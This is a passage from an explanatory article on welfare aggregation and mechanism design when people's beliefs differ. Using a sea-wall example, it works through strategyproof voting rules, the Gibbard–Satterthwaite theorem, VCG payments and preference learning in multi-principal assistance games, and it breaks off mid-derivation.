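# Honest Preference Reports and Welfare Aggregation When People's Beliefs Differ

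## The problem and the terms it needs

Welfare aggregation combines the interests of several people into one decision that applies to all of them. It is harder when those people expect different things to happen, and harder still when the decision-maker can learn what they want and expect only from what they report. Two branches of economic theory study these problems. Social choice theory covers how to combine people's interests into one choice, and mechanism design covers how to write the rules of a decision so that people with private information have a reason to reveal it.

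The *assistant* is the person, institution or AI system that collects reports and chooses for the group. A *principal* is a person on whose behalf it chooses. A trustee who invests for a family is an assistant, and so is a software agent that two firms run together. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, has worked on the software case. In a 2020 interview with Filan on the AXRP podcast, he said he wanted people with different beliefs, and not only different preferences, to share control of AI systems because sharing is fairer and because people who can share a powerful system don't need to fight over it.

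Principals may disagree about how good an outcome would be, which is a disagreement of values, or about how likely it is, which is a disagreement of beliefs. Either alone can make them disagree about a plan, so disagreement about a plan does not by itself show whether their values or their beliefs differ.

### The sea-wall example

An invented example shows the difference between the two. Ana, Ben and Chen own land near the same stretch of shore, and an assistant must decide whether to build a sea wall there before anyone knows whether a flood will come. The figures are in thousands of dollars relative to not building, so not building counts as 0 for everyone, whether or not there is a flood.

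| | Wall, if it floods | Wall, if it stays dry | Probability of flood | Expected value of the wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | +60 | −20 | 0.5 | +20 |
| Ben | +60 | −20 | 0.1 | −12 |
| Chen | −30 | +10 | 0.1 | +6 |

Chen loses in a flood because the wall diverts water onto his land. The last column gives each person's expected value, calculated with that person's own probabilities, which is 0.5 × 60 − 0.5 × 20 = 20 for Ana, 0.1 × 60 − 0.9 × 20 = −12 for Ben, and −0.1 × 30 + 0.9 × 10 = 6 for Chen.

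Ana and Ben have the same values and disagree about the wall only because Ana thinks a flood is five times as likely as Ben does. Ben and Chen share a belief about the flood and disagree only because their values differ. Ana and Chen differ in both belief and values, but both want the wall. For anyone with Ana's values, the wall is worth building when the probability of a flood is above 0.25, and for anyone with Chen's values, when it is below 0.25. Ana wants the wall because she expects a flood and Chen wants it because he doesn't, so they would not both want it if they agreed on the probability.

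An assistant that took a simple vote would hear yes, no, yes, and would learn nothing of this.

### States, acts and expected utility

The standard vocabulary comes from the statistician Leonard Savage. Bahel and Sprumont (2020), in *Strategyproof Choice of Social Acts*, carry it over to groups. A *state* is one complete way the uncertain facts may turn out; the example has two, flood and dry. An *act* is a plan that yields an outcome in each state. "Build" is an act, and its outcomes are a wall with a flood and a wall without one. Each person has a utility for every outcome and a probability for every state, and the *subjective expected utility* of an act is the sum over states of the one weighted by the other:

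$$EU_i(f) = \sum_s p_i(s)\, u_i(f(s))$$

Here $f(s)$ is the outcome of act $f$ in state $s$, and the subscript $i$ marks whose probabilities and utilities they are. Both can differ from person to person, and most of the difficulty of the subject comes from differences in the probabilities $p_i$. The example treats money as utility, so a sure 20 is worth the same as an even chance of 40 or nothing.

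Not every imaginable act is available. Bahel and Sprumont give the example of a couple deciding whether to insure a house against fire. They can pay the premium in both states or in neither, but not only in the state where the house burns. Similarly, Ana and Ben would both like "build the wall if it floods, otherwise don't", but nobody can offer it to them.

*Ex ante* means before the state is known, and *ex post* means after. An ex ante judgement of an act is based on each person's expected utility, which depends on that person's beliefs. An ex post judgement is made separately for each state, based on what people actually get in it, without using probabilities. *Ex post welfare* is the group's welfare in each state, judged this way. Under the *ex ante Pareto principle*, the group should prefer one act to another if everyone in it does, each by their own beliefs.

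A plan can be ex post efficient without being ex ante efficient, as another example from Bahel and Sprumont shows. Ann and Bob must choose an airport site. Ann's favourite is site a and Bob's is site b. They agree to choose a if horse 1 wins a two-horse race and b if horse 2 wins. Whichever horse wins, one of them gets their favourite site, so changing the site afterwards would hurt that person. The plan is therefore ex post efficient. But suppose Ann thinks horse 2 will probably win and Bob thinks horse 1 will. Both would then prefer to swap the sites, since each would expect to get their favourite, so the original plan is not ex ante efficient. Ex ante efficiency is the stronger requirement when the group can choose the outcome in each state separately, because if an act could be improved for everyone in some state, it could also be improved for everyone in expectation.

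In the sea-wall example, neither ex ante nor ex post efficiency rules out either act. Ex ante, Ben loses if the group builds the wall, and Ana and Chen lose if it doesn't. Ex post, Chen loses from the wall if there is a flood, and Ana and Ben lose from it if the weather stays dry. Whether the group should build therefore depends on the rule that combines the three people's interests.

### Mechanisms and honest reports

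The assistant does not know the numbers in the table and has to ask for them. A *mechanism* is a fixed rule that turns reports into a decision and, where allowed, payments. The notion goes back to the economist Leonid Hurwicz, who described a mechanism as a communication system in which participants send messages and a rule set in advance assigns an outcome to every possible collection of messages (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, *Mechanism Design Theory*, 2007). A participant's *type* is whatever they privately know. In a *direct* mechanism, each participant's message is a statement of their type, which may be true or false. Here, a principal's type consists of their values and probabilities, and they may lie about either.

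Economists use two main standards of honesty. A mechanism is *strategyproof* if an honest report is best for each person whatever the others report. It is *Bayesian incentive compatible* if an honest report is best for each person on average, given their beliefs about the others and assuming the others report honestly.

Myerson's Nobel lecture, *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory* (2007), illustrates the difference with a sale. An object is worth either 0 or 80 dollars to its seller and either 20 or 100 dollars to a possible buyer. Each knows only their own value and thinks the other's two values are equally likely. A mediator asks both for their values in confidence and recommends a trade whenever the buyer's stated value is higher, at the price halfway between the two. This plan fails, though it sounds fair, because a seller whose true value is 0 earns more by lying. If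 he is honest, he sells for 10 dollars to a buyer with value 20 or for 50 to a buyer with value 100, an average profit of 30. If he claims 80, he sells only to the buyer with value 100, but for 90, an average profit of 45.

Myerson repairs the plan. Two eager traders, a seller with value 0 and a buyer with value 100, still trade for certain at 50. When only one of the two is eager, the trade goes through with probability 5/6, at a price of 20 if the eager one is the seller and 80 if it is the buyer. The seller with value 0 then averages 33.33 dollars whether he lies or not, and honesty is an equilibrium, meaning that neither person gains by lying if the other is honest. However, there is a 1 in 12 chance that a trade that would have helped both people does not happen.

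The repaired plan is Bayesian incentive compatible, but it is not strategyproof. Myerson points out that if the seller learned that the buyer had reported 100, lying would bring him 66.67 on average, compared with 50 for honesty. The plan also fails if the seller doesn't know the report but puts the chance of a high buyer at 0.6 instead of 0.5, because lying then brings him 40 on average and honesty 36.67. Bayesian incentive compatibility depends on the designer's assumptions about what people believe about one another, which is awkward when the problem is that beliefs differ. Strategyproofness doesn't need those assumptions, so it is harder to achieve.

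There are infinitely many possible mechanisms, including ones with bidding rounds, vetoes or haggling. The *revelation principle* lets a designer consider only direct mechanisms, because for any equilibrium of any mechanism, some direct mechanism produces the same outcomes with everyone reporting honestly.

Let m(t) be the message that a person of type t sends in a given equilibrium of the original mechanism. In the new mechanism, people report their types, and a report of t′ has the same effect that the message m(t′) had in the original. A person of type t could therefore gain by reporting t′ only if she could have gained in the original mechanism by sending m(t′) instead of m(t). She could not have, because m(t) was already her best message in that equilibrium, so honest reporting is an equilibrium of the new mechanism. For example, if Ana's best move under the original rule is to double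 her stated gain from the wall, the new rule doubles her honest figure for her.

The same argument works for strategyproofness, with "best whatever the others do" in place of "best on average". Its main use is in proving impossibility results, because if no honest direct mechanism reaches a goal, then no mechanism of any kind reaches it in equilibrium.

It still has limits. Honest reporting may be only one of several equilibria, and the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences warns that people may settle into a worse one. Myerson's version requires a mediator whom everyone trusts to keep reports confidential and follow the announced plan. In the Bayesian version, the designer must know m to imitate it, which again requires knowing what people believe about each other.

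### Differing information and differing priors

A *prior* is the probability a person holds before seeing some evidence, and a *posterior* is the probability they hold afterwards. Two people's posteriors can differ because they saw different evidence or because they started from different priors.

The different beliefs in the table above could come from different information or different priors. Suppose all three landowners started with a flood probability of 0.1, and only Ana consulted a forecasting service, which gives a warning nine times in ten when a flood is coming and one time in ten when it isn't. She received a warning. A flood with a warning had probability 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, and a warning without a flood had probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, so Ana is now at 0.5. If she shows the warning to the others and they trust it, they move to 0.5 as well. Ben's expected value for the wall rises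 from −12 to +20, and Chen's falls from +6 to −10. Now suppose instead that Ana started at 0.5 and never consulted the service. She has no evidence to share, so talking to the others would leave the difference in their priors unchanged.

Some theorists deny that the second story can be true of rational people. The economist John Harsanyi held that people who have always received the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities. Much of economics has followed him, and Morris (1995) asked why in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*. Savage's theory derives both utilities and probabilities separately for each person, but in practice economists treated only the utilities as personal.

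If Harsanyi is right, a theorem of Aumann's applies. *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976) proves that if two people have the same prior, and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, then those posteriors are equal. *Common knowledge* is a strong condition, requiring that both people know something, that each knows the other knows it, and so on without end. The proof uses averaging over the smallest set of states that is common knowledge between them. The first person's information splits this set exactly into pieces, each containing states that person cannot tell apart. That person's posterior is the same in every piece, so it is also the probability of the event over the whole set. The same holds for the second person, whose information splits the set differently. Since they share a prior, the event has only one probability over the whole set, so the two posteriors must be equal.

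Two people can know each other's posteriors and still disagree. Aumann gives an example with four equally likely states, 1 to 4, and the event {1, 4}. One person can tell only whether the state is in {1, 2} or {3, 4}. The other can tell only whether it is in {1, 2, 3} or is 4. In state 1, the first person's posterior is 1/2 and the second's is 1/3, and each knows the other's figure. But the second person can't rule out state 3, where the first would be unsure whether the second's figure was 1/3 or 1. The second person therefore doesn't know that the first knows the second's figure, so the posteriors are not common knowledge.

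The theorem does support having people exchange their estimates. Suppose two people with the same uniform prior about a coin's bias each see a different toss. One sees heads and puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3, while the other sees tails and puts it at 1/3. When they share these figures, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2. If neither knows how many tosses the other has seen, one exchange may not be enough to bring them to agreement, but Aumann's result implies that their figures would eventually match if they kept exchanging them.

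Real disputes mostly don't end in agreement. Aumann allowed that his result might count as evidence against Harsanyi, since people who respect one another's opinions do strongly disagree, but he thought the evidence inconclusive because each may suspect the other of systematic bias. When Filan asked Critch whether persistent disagreement was simply irrational, Critch replied that the theorem's assumptions are nowhere near true of people. In his view, no two people have the same prior, because people differ genetically and culturally. He also doubted that people in a dispute reach common knowledge even of what they disagree about. Two people may make opposite predictions about whether a loss of privacy would leave people distressed, without discovering that one of them counts mild unease as distress. People also change their minds just by thinking, with no new evidence, which the theorem's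 idealised reasoners never do.

A shared prior would not guarantee agreement either. In *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, Lederman identifies four assumptions that Aumann uses in his proof but omits from his statement of the theorem. They include common knowledge of which prior people share and common knowledge that each person updates on it by the standard rule. Lederman constructs cases in which people share a prior, update correctly, and have common knowledge of each other's posteriors, but still disagree because they lack one of these further pieces of common knowledge. So persistent disagreement does not prove that people's priors differ, though it is quite possible that they do.

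Evidence might reduce the differences over time. *Learning and Disagreement in an Uncertain World*, by Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, cites earlier results showing that two people with different priors who watch the same endless sequence of signals will, under mild conditions, come to agree if they are certain how to interpret the signals. But landowners deciding about a wall have only a few decades of tide records, and may well disagree about what the records mean.

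An assistant also can't easily find out which kind of disagreement it faces. *Approximately Common Priors* (Lipman, 1995) shows that as long as people agree on which states are possible, any model with different priors can be matched by one with a common prior, through any finite number of levels of belief about belief. An assistant could ask Ana what she thinks, what she thinks Ben thinks, and what she thinks Ben thinks she thinks, and wherever it stopped, her answers would fit both a common prior and different priors. It should still ask to see her evidence, since that is the easiest way to reduce the disagreement, but some disagreement will usually remain when the decision whether to build has to be made.

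## Getting honest reports of values, without and with payments

An assistant can put off the problem of beliefs by asking people only how much they want each plan. Ana's +20 for the wall already has her flood probability multiplied into it, so the assistant can compare plans without separating her values from her beliefs. It still has to get her to report the figure honestly, which is hard when there are more than two plans and no payments.

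### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

Suppose the landowners have a third option, which is to restore the dunes, and rank the options as follows.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | wall | dunes | nothing |
| Ben | nothing | dunes | wall |
| Chen | dunes | wall | nothing |

The assistant holds a plurality vote, in which each person names one option and the option with the most votes wins. If there is a tie, nobody builds anything. Honest votes split three ways, so nothing is built, which is the worst outcome for Chen. He can do better by voting for the wall, which then wins 2–1. Ana can also do better by voting for the dunes, if only she switches. But if both switch, the votes split three ways again. Each person's best vote therefore depends on how they expect the others to vote.

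Other voting rules have the same problem, as Allan Gibbard proved in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes* (1973) and Mark Satterthwaite proved independently. In *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance* (1977), Gibbard states that any rule that picks a single option from ranked ballots, without using chance, is manipulable, is dictatorial, or allows at most two possible outcomes. A rule is manipulable if it is not strategyproof, and dictatorial if one fixed person always gets their favourite among the possible outcomes. The theorem assumes that people may rank the options in any order.

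*Arrow's theorem and the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem* (Reny, 2001) gives a short proof. It starts with a strategyproof rule under which every option can win for some set of rankings. Under such a rule, a winner keeps winning as long as no one moves it below an option they had ranked it above. Suppose the dunes win, Ana changes her ranking without moving the dunes below anything, and the wall wins instead. She must have preferred the dunes to the wall before the change, or she would already have gained by reporting the new ranking. Since the dunes haven't fallen, she still prefers them, so she would now gain by reporting her old ranking, which contradicts strategyproofness. It follows that an option everyone ranks first must win, because the assistant could start from any rankings under which it wins and raise it to the top of each one without changing the winner.

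We now call three of the options a, b and c, and suppose everyone ranks a first and b last, so that a wins. We then raise b to the top of one person's ranking after another. Once b is first for everyone it must win, so some person's change switches the winner from a to b. We call her the pivot. Just before the switch, she has a first and b second. Starting from the rankings at that moment, we move a to last place for everyone who changed before her, and to just above b for everyone after her.

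Option a still wins after the drops. If the pivot made her change now, b would still win, because the drops never lower b. Her change only swaps a and b, so without it the winner must be a or b. If b won, it would also win after the drops were undone, because undoing them doesn't lower b either. But a is known to win in that case, so the winner must be a.

If everyone moves c above b without moving anything past a, a still wins. If the people after the pivot then swap a and b, everyone but her ranks a last. Only a and b have moved, so one of them wins. It can't be b, because everyone prefers c to b, and raising c to the top of every ranking would leave b winning against a unanimous first choice. So a wins even though everyone but the pivot ranks it last. In any other case where she ranks a first, everyone else ranks a at least as high as here, so a still wins. By the same argument, every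 option has a person with this power. It must be the same person each time, because two people with power over different options could each rank their own option first, and both options can't win.

*A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives* (2011) shows that chances to manipulate a vote are not very rare. If a voting rule for three options is far from being a dictatorship and far from having only two possible winners, a random lie by a random voter succeeds with non-negligible probability. This result assumes that all rankings are equally likely, which is not true of real voters' rankings.

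### Rules that use chance

In a random ballot, everyone names a favourite, the assistant draws one ballot at random, and the option on it wins. Nobody can gain by lying, because a ballot affects the outcome only if it is drawn, and then the option it names wins.

Gibbard (1977) considers rules that may give each option a probability of winning. Such a rule is strategyproof if no misreport can raise a person's expected utility, whatever utilities lie behind their ranking. He proves that every strategyproof rule amounts to a lottery over simpler rules, each of which either depends on only one person's ballot or has only two possible outcomes. One example is to draw two options at random and hold a majority vote between them. That rule can reject an option that everyone ranks first, because the option may not be drawn. The only strategyproof rules that never choose an option when everyone prefers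 some other option to it are *random dictatorships*, which pick one person according to fixed probabilities and choose that person's favourite. Lederer (2025), in *Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions*, notes that treating all voters alike also requires these probabilities to be equal.

Random dictatorship is fair in one sense, but it can't select a compromise. Suppose Ana values the wall at 1, the dunes at 0.9 and nothing at 0, while Ben values nothing at 1, the dunes at 0.9 and the wall at 0. A fair draw between them gives each an expected 0.5. Restoring the dunes would give each of them 0.9, but that option can't win because it is nobody's first choice. Gibbard shows that a case like this exists for any random dictatorship in which more than one person could be drawn, so with three or more options, only an outright dictatorship is both strategyproof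 and ex ante efficient. Dutta, Peters and Sen (2005), in *Strategy-proof Cardinal Decision Schemes*, describe an extreme version with 1,000 voters and 1,001 options, in which every voter has a different favourite and all rank the remaining option second, but that option can never win.

Asking people for utilities can uncover compromises that ranked ballots miss, such as the dunes, which Ana and Ben both value at 0.9, but it can also give people a reason to lie. Suppose the assistant chooses an option that neither person puts first but both rate above 0.5, if there is one, and otherwise tosses a coin between their favourites. With honest reports, the assistant finds the compromise in the case above. But suppose Ben instead values the dunes at 1, doing nothing at 0.9 and the wall at 0. If he reports this honestly, the only possible compromise is doing nothing, which Ana rates at 0, so the assistant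 tosses a coin between the wall and the dunes and Ben's expected utility is 0.5. If he claims that doing nothing is his favourite and rates the dunes at 0.9, the assistant chooses the dunes for certain.

Aanund Hylland proved in an unpublished 1980 paper that even when people report full utilities, a rule that is strategyproof and always picks a unanimous favourite must be a random dictatorship. Dutta and colleagues give a simpler proof. They also find that other rules become possible if people cannot notice differences in utility below some minimum size, but these rules approach random dictatorship as that minimum shrinks towards zero.

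In 1978, Gibbard extended his result to procedures that accept any kind of message. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, apply it to a robot that learns what several people want by watching them act. *Strategy-Proof Probabilistic Social Choice Correspondences under Conditional Expected Utility* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for rules that may return several options at once. All these results concern lotteries with known odds. Bahel and Sprumont show that additional strategyproof rules exist when people disagree about the odds.

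Lederer gets more decisive rules by requiring only that people with certain utilities can't gain by lying. In the three-way plurality vote above, suppose the assistant breaks the tie by drawing one of the ballots. Let Ana value the wall at 1, the dunes at x and nothing at 0. She expects (1 + x)/3 if she votes honestly and gets x for certain if she votes for the dunes, so honesty is better for her if x is below one half. Lederer generalizes this to a rule under which an option wins outright if all but k voters put it first, and otherwise a random ballot decides. Under this rule, voters can't gain by lying if the utility gap between their first and second choices is at least k times the gap between their second and last. He also shows that for people who are nearly indifferent between their top two options, no strategyproof rule that avoids unanimously disliked outcomes can be much more decisive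 than the random ballot. So the assistant needs some reason, other than people's own word, to think they care strongly about their first choices.

### Two options, or options along a line

With two options, majority vote is strategyproof, because voting for the option you like less can only help it win. In the original sea-wall example, Ana and Chen outvote Ben 2–1, and the group builds the wall. But the vote ignores how much each person gains or loses. Ben's loss of 12 counts the same as Chen's gain of 6, and the wall would still win if Ben stood to lose 1,000.

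An assistant with more than two options can't get the same protection by asking people which ones to drop until two are left, because they could lie about which to drop. Something other than their preferences, such as a deadline or a legal limit, has to narrow the options to two.

Honest rules also exist when the options lie along a line and preferences are *single-peaked*, meaning each person has a favourite point and likes options less the further they are from it on either side. Suppose five landowners have agreed to build a wall, and their favourite heights are 1, 2, 3, 5 and 9 metres. The assistant asks for these heights and builds the wall to the median, 3 metres.

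The person who wants 3 metres has no reason to lie, because the median is already 3. The people who want 5 and 9 would like a higher wall, but any report above 3 leaves the median at 3, and a report below 3 can only lower it. Similarly, the people who want 1 and 2 would like a lower wall, but a false report from either of them can only leave the median at 3 or raise it. The same argument works for any set of numbers, so the median rule is strategyproof.

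Taking the mean of the same five numbers gives 4, but this rule is not strategyproof. If the person who wants 5 metres reports 10, the total rises from 20 to 25 and the mean becomes 5. Larger exaggerations move the mean further, so the person who wants 9 could instead get it by reporting 34.

The three rankings of wall, dunes and nothing are also single-peaked if the options are ordered by how much people would build: nothing, dunes, wall. The dunes are the median favourite and beat each of the other options 2–1 head to head, which makes them a *Condorcet winner*. If such a winner always exists, choosing it is strategyproof. A voter could gain by lying only if the lie made an option they prefer beat the current winner head to head. But their honest report already supports that option over the winner, so no lie can add to its votes. *Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes on Super Condorcet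 Domains* (Brandt, 2023) shows that when the number of voters is odd and a Condorcet winner always exists, the only strategyproof rules that let every option win are this one, dictatorships and lotteries over these rules.

The restriction must hold for the reported preferences as well as the true ones. Suppose Ana falsely ranks the dunes last. Then the wall beats doing nothing, doing nothing beats the dunes, and the dunes beat the wall, each by 2–1. There is no Condorcet winner, so the assistant must use some other rule. If it picks one of the three at random, Ana gains by lying whenever she values the dunes less than half as much as the wall. The median rule prevents this by asking people only for their favourite point.

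Most of the benefit disappears when choices have two or more dimensions, such as the height and length of a wall. Dutta and colleagues cite their earlier result that allowing people to trade off the dimensions in any way leads back to random dictatorship, even if everyone has a single favourite combination. But if each person's best height doesn't depend on the length, the assistant can take one median for height and another for length.

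### Linking many decisions

An assistant that makes many decisions for the same people can limit how often each person claims to care strongly. Suppose Ana and Ben face ten separate yes-or-no questions and disagree about all of them. Getting her way is worth 10 to Ana on five of the questions and 1 on the rest. Ben also values getting his way at 10 on five questions and 1 on the rest, but which five matter more to him is unrelated to which five matter more to her. Each of them labels every question "important" or "minor". If only one of them calls a question important, the assistant sides with that person. If their labels match, it tosses a coin.

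With unlimited labels, both would call every question important, a coin toss would decide each one, and each person would expect 27.5 in total. Now suppose each may use the "important" label exactly five times. Labeling a question important raises Ana's chance of winning it by one half whatever Ben does, from one half to one if he calls it minor and from zero to one half if he calls it important. So she does best to use her labels on the five questions worth 10 to her. She then wins those questions three times in four and the others one time in four, for an expected total of 38.75.

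Matthew Jackson and Hugo Sonnenschein developed this idea in 2007 for a wide range of decisions, requiring each person's reports to match the frequencies the designer expects. Bahel and Sprumont point out that such mechanisms work only if the designer and the participants have statistical information about preferences. If seven of the ten questions really matter to Ana, the limit forces her to call two of them minor. Over hundreds of questions, the share that really matter to her will usually be close to what the designer expects, provided that expectation is correct.

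The honesty is also only Bayesian in most cases. If Ana and Ben sometimes agreed, and she could guess on which questions, she would save her labels for the questions on which they disagreed. Linking also doesn't help an assistant that has only one sea wall to decide about. Such an assistant could discourage lying in other ways, and Fickinger and colleagues study one in which people show their preferences through actions that have consequences for themselves.

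### Charging people for their influence

Payments let the assistant account for the strength of people's preferences in a single decision. The standard method is the *Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism* (VCG), named after the economists William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves. It assumes that each person's satisfaction equals the decision's value to them minus what they pay.

Let $v_i(d)$ be person i's true value for decision d and $r_i(d)$ the value they report. The assistant chooses the decision $d^*$ with the highest total reported value. Suppose it also pays each person the sum of what everyone else reports for that decision. Person i then ends up with

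$$v_i(d^*) + \sum_{j \neq i} r_j(d^*)$$

while the assistant has chosen $d^*$ to maximise

$$r_i(d) + \sum_{j \neq i} r_j(d).$$

If i reports honestly, the two expressions are the same, so the assistant picks the decision that is best for i. A lie can only make the assistant maximise something else. This is true whatever the others report, so the mechanism is strategyproof.

These payments would be ruinously expensive. But the assistant can subtract from each person's payment any amount that doesn't depend on that person's own report, since this leaves their incentives unchanged. The usual choice is the highest total that the others could have had if person i had not taken part. After this subtraction, person i owes

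$$p_i = \max_d \sum_{j \neq i} r_j(d) - \sum_{j \neq i} r_j(d^*)$$

which is the loss that their participation causes to everyone else.

In the sea-wall example with two options, the reports are +20, −12 and +6. They add up to +14, so the assistant builds the wall.

| | Own value | Others' total from the wall | Decision without this person | Payment | Value after payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
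| Ana | +20 | −6 | no wall | 6 | +14 |
| Ben | −12 | +26 | wall | 0 | −12 |
| Chen | +6 | +8 | wall | 0 | +6 |

Without Ana, the group would not build, and Ben and Chen would have a total of 0. With her, the group builds and their total is −6, so she pays 6. Neither Ben nor Chen changes the decision, so they pay nothing.

None of them can gain by being the only one to lie. Ana gets the wall for the same payment of 6 if she reports any value above 6. If she reports a value below 6, she loses the wall, which would have left her 14 better off after her payment. Ben can stop the wall only by claiming a loss of more than 26, and he would then owe 26 to avoid a loss of 12. Chen already gets the wall he wants without paying.

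Two people can still gain by acting together. Suppose Chen reports 13 instead of 6. Without Ana, the reports now add up to +1, so the group would build the wall anyway and she owes nothing. Chen also owes nothing, because the group would build it without him too. Ana saves 6 and can give Chen part of it. Any report above 12 from Chen has the same effect.

Collusion can also change the decision. Suppose Ben stood to lose 100 from the wall, so that the honest total was −74. If Ana and Chen each report 1,000, the assistant builds the wall and charges neither of them, because either report alone outweighs Ben's. Ana could do the same alone if she registered under two names.

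The mechanism also leaves the assistant with money that it can't safely give back to the group. Suppose the assistant gave Ana's payment of 6 to Ben, who loses from the wall. If Ben expected this, he would report −25. The total would still be positive, at +1, so the wall would go ahead, but Ana would owe 19 and Ben would collect it. To keep Ben honest, the assistant has to send the money to someone outside the group.

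VCG gives people a reason to report honestly how much they would pay for a plan, but that amount still depends on their beliefs. If Ana put the chance of a flood at 0.1, as the others do, her value would be −12, the total would be −18, and the assistant would not build.

### Keeping the money in the group

The *expected-externality mechanism*, which the economists Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet developed in the 1970s, keeps all payments within the group. Under VCG, a person's charge depends on what the others actually report, whereas here the designer works out in advance a payment for each report a person could make, based on what the others are expected to report. The others can't change that payment by lying, so the assistant can give it to them or collect it from them without affecting their honesty.

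Suppose Ana would gain either 20 or 5 from a wall and Ben would lose either 12 or 2. Each knows only their own figure, and everyone, including the designer, thinks all four combinations are equally likely. The assistant builds the wall if Ana's reported gain exceeds Ben's reported loss, which happens unless she reports 5 and he reports 12.

If Ana reports 20, the assistant always builds, and Ben's expected loss is 7. If she reports 5, it builds only when he would lose 2, so his expected loss is 1. She pays him this expected loss. Ben's report also changes Ana's expected gain. If he reports a loss of 12, she gets the wall half the time, and her expected gain is 10 (half of 20). If he reports 2, she always gets it, and her expected gain is 12.5. So she pays him an extra 2.5 if he reports the smaller loss.

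Honesty is now best for both of them on average. If Ana's gain is really 20, an honest report is worth 20 − 7 = 13 to her, and a report of 5 is worth 10 − 1 = 9. She may also owe Ben the extra 2.5, but her report doesn't affect that. If Ben's loss is really 12, his expected loss is 6 if he reports honestly and 12 − 2.5 = 9.5 if he claims 2. Honesty is also best in the other two cases, and no money leaves the group.

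The mechanism fails if Ana doesn't share the designer's beliefs about Ben. Suppose her gain is 20 and she thinks there is a 0.8 chance that his loss is only 2. If she claims a gain of 5, she pays 1 and expects to get the wall with probability 0.8, for an expected net gain of 16 − 1 = 15, compared with 13 if she is honest. So she lies, and if Ben's loss turns out to be 12, the wall isn't built even though it would have given the group a net gain of 8. The designer could recalculate her charge using her own beliefs about Ben, but would have to ask her for them, and she could lie about those too. VCG avoids this problem because it is strategyproof.

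### When some people can't afford to pay

Both payment mechanisms treat a dollar as worth the same to everyone. Suppose Ben is much poorer than the others, so losing 1,000 dollars hurts him three times as much as it would hurt them. By that measure, his loss of 12 counts as 36 and the total is −10, so the group should not build, but under ordinary VCG it still would.

The assistant can correct for this by multiplying Ben's reports by three and dividing his payments by three. The mechanism stays strategyproof as long as the weight depends on something Ben can't misreport. With this weighting, the group doesn't build the wall. But Ben has changed the decision at a cost of 26 to the others, so he owes a third of that, about 8.7. He is still better off than he would be with the wall, but he is the poorest of the three and has to pay to avoid a harm.

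The argument for VCG also assumes that people can pay whatever their honest report leads to. If Ana had only 4 to spend, she could not pay the 6 she owes in the original example, and no report would get her the wall for less. The group would lose a wall worth 14 in total because one person was short of cash. Bahel and Sprumont leave payments out of their model for a related reason. They observe that modern societies don't mix money with voting because they want to give citizens equal weight whatever their wealth.

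### What to check before choosing a mechanism

A designer should start with the options. If only two are feasible, the designer can use majority vote without knowing anything about the voters, and only has to decide whether it is acceptable to ignore how strongly people feel. If there are more, facts about the options may limit how people can rank them. A wall's height is a good candidate for the median rule because people who want 3 metres will almost always prefer 4 to 9. A choice among three contractors probably isn't, and arranging them by price doesn't make people's preferences single-peaked. If the same people had no reason to distort their past decisions, those decisions can help test whether preferences are single-peaked and can supply the frequencies needed for linking.

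Before charging anyone, the designer should find out who could coordinate their reports, whether one person could appear as several, and whether everyone could pay the largest charge they might face for reporting honestly. The designer should also send the money somewhere it won't reward anyone for a false report. To use the expected-externality mechanism instead, the designer needs good evidence that the participants share the probabilities used to calculate the charges.

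Whether people can refuse to take part also matters. Ben ends up 12 worse off under VCG and would stay out if he could block the wall by doing so. Promising to compensate him for whatever loss he reports would give him a reason to exaggerate it. Myerson's plan for the sale had to give up some worthwhile trades because either trader could walk away.

Whatever the designer chooses, they can test it first by taking plausible values for each person and searching for the false report that would benefit that person most. Repeating the search for every pair of people would have found Chen's report of 13.

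## Learning preferences from demonstrations and labels that people can bias

AI systems often learn what people want by watching them work or asking them to choose between two answers. People who know that a system is learning from them can change what they do to influence it, so honesty is a problem here just as it is when people fill in a ballot or name a sum of money.

### Assistance games with several principals

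An *assistance game* models a robot that helps a person without knowing that person's goals. Both get the same payoff, but only the person knows what produces it, so the robot has to learn from what the person does. The person therefore has an incentive to teach it well. This can mean acting differently than they would alone, since a more instructive demonstration may leave both better off.

In two papers from 2020, Fickinger and colleagues extend the model to several people with different payoffs and call the result a *multi-principal assistance game*. The robot tries to maximise the sum of everyone's payoffs, but each person cares only about their own, so a person may gain by misleading the robot.

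The papers concentrate on a version in which the people act first. Each person performs the task, which produces a *trajectory*, the full sequence of situations and actions. The robot sees all the trajectories, works out what rewards would explain them (called *inverse reinforcement learning*), and then acts by itself. Suppose Ana and Ben share a machine that can plant dune grass or clear drains. Each operates it for a ten-hour day, and afterwards it runs without them.

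A demonstration in this game works like a ballot. If a task has a fixed number of steps and finitely many situations and actions, it has finitely many trajectories. The robot's learning method is then a rule that takes one trajectory from each person and returns a lottery over trajectories, and Gibbard's 1978 theorem covers all such rules. So if the demonstrations matter to people only through their effect on the robot, and people's rewards can take any form, every strategyproof learning method is a lottery over rules that each either depend on only one person's demonstration or always choose between the same two trajectories.

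The theorem would not apply if people's preferences were restricted, as the median rule requires. Fickinger and colleagues doubt that such a restriction would work for most real tasks, because a person may like several very different ways of doing a task and dislike everything in between. They also leave out payments.

### Why averaging demonstrations rewards exaggeration

Many learning methods describe a trajectory by its *features*, such as the hours spent on the dunes, and assume that a person's reward is a weighted sum of them. Let $\phi(\tau)$ be the list of feature totals for trajectory $\tau$, and $w$ the list of weights. The robot assumes that people choose good trajectories more often than bad ones but make mistakes, so that the probability of a trajectory is proportional to $e^{w \cdot \phi(\tau)}$. It then looks for the single set of weights that makes all N demonstrations most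 probable. At that point the derivative of the log-probability is zero, which gives

$$\mathbb{E}_w[\phi(\tau)] = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \phi(\tau_i)$$

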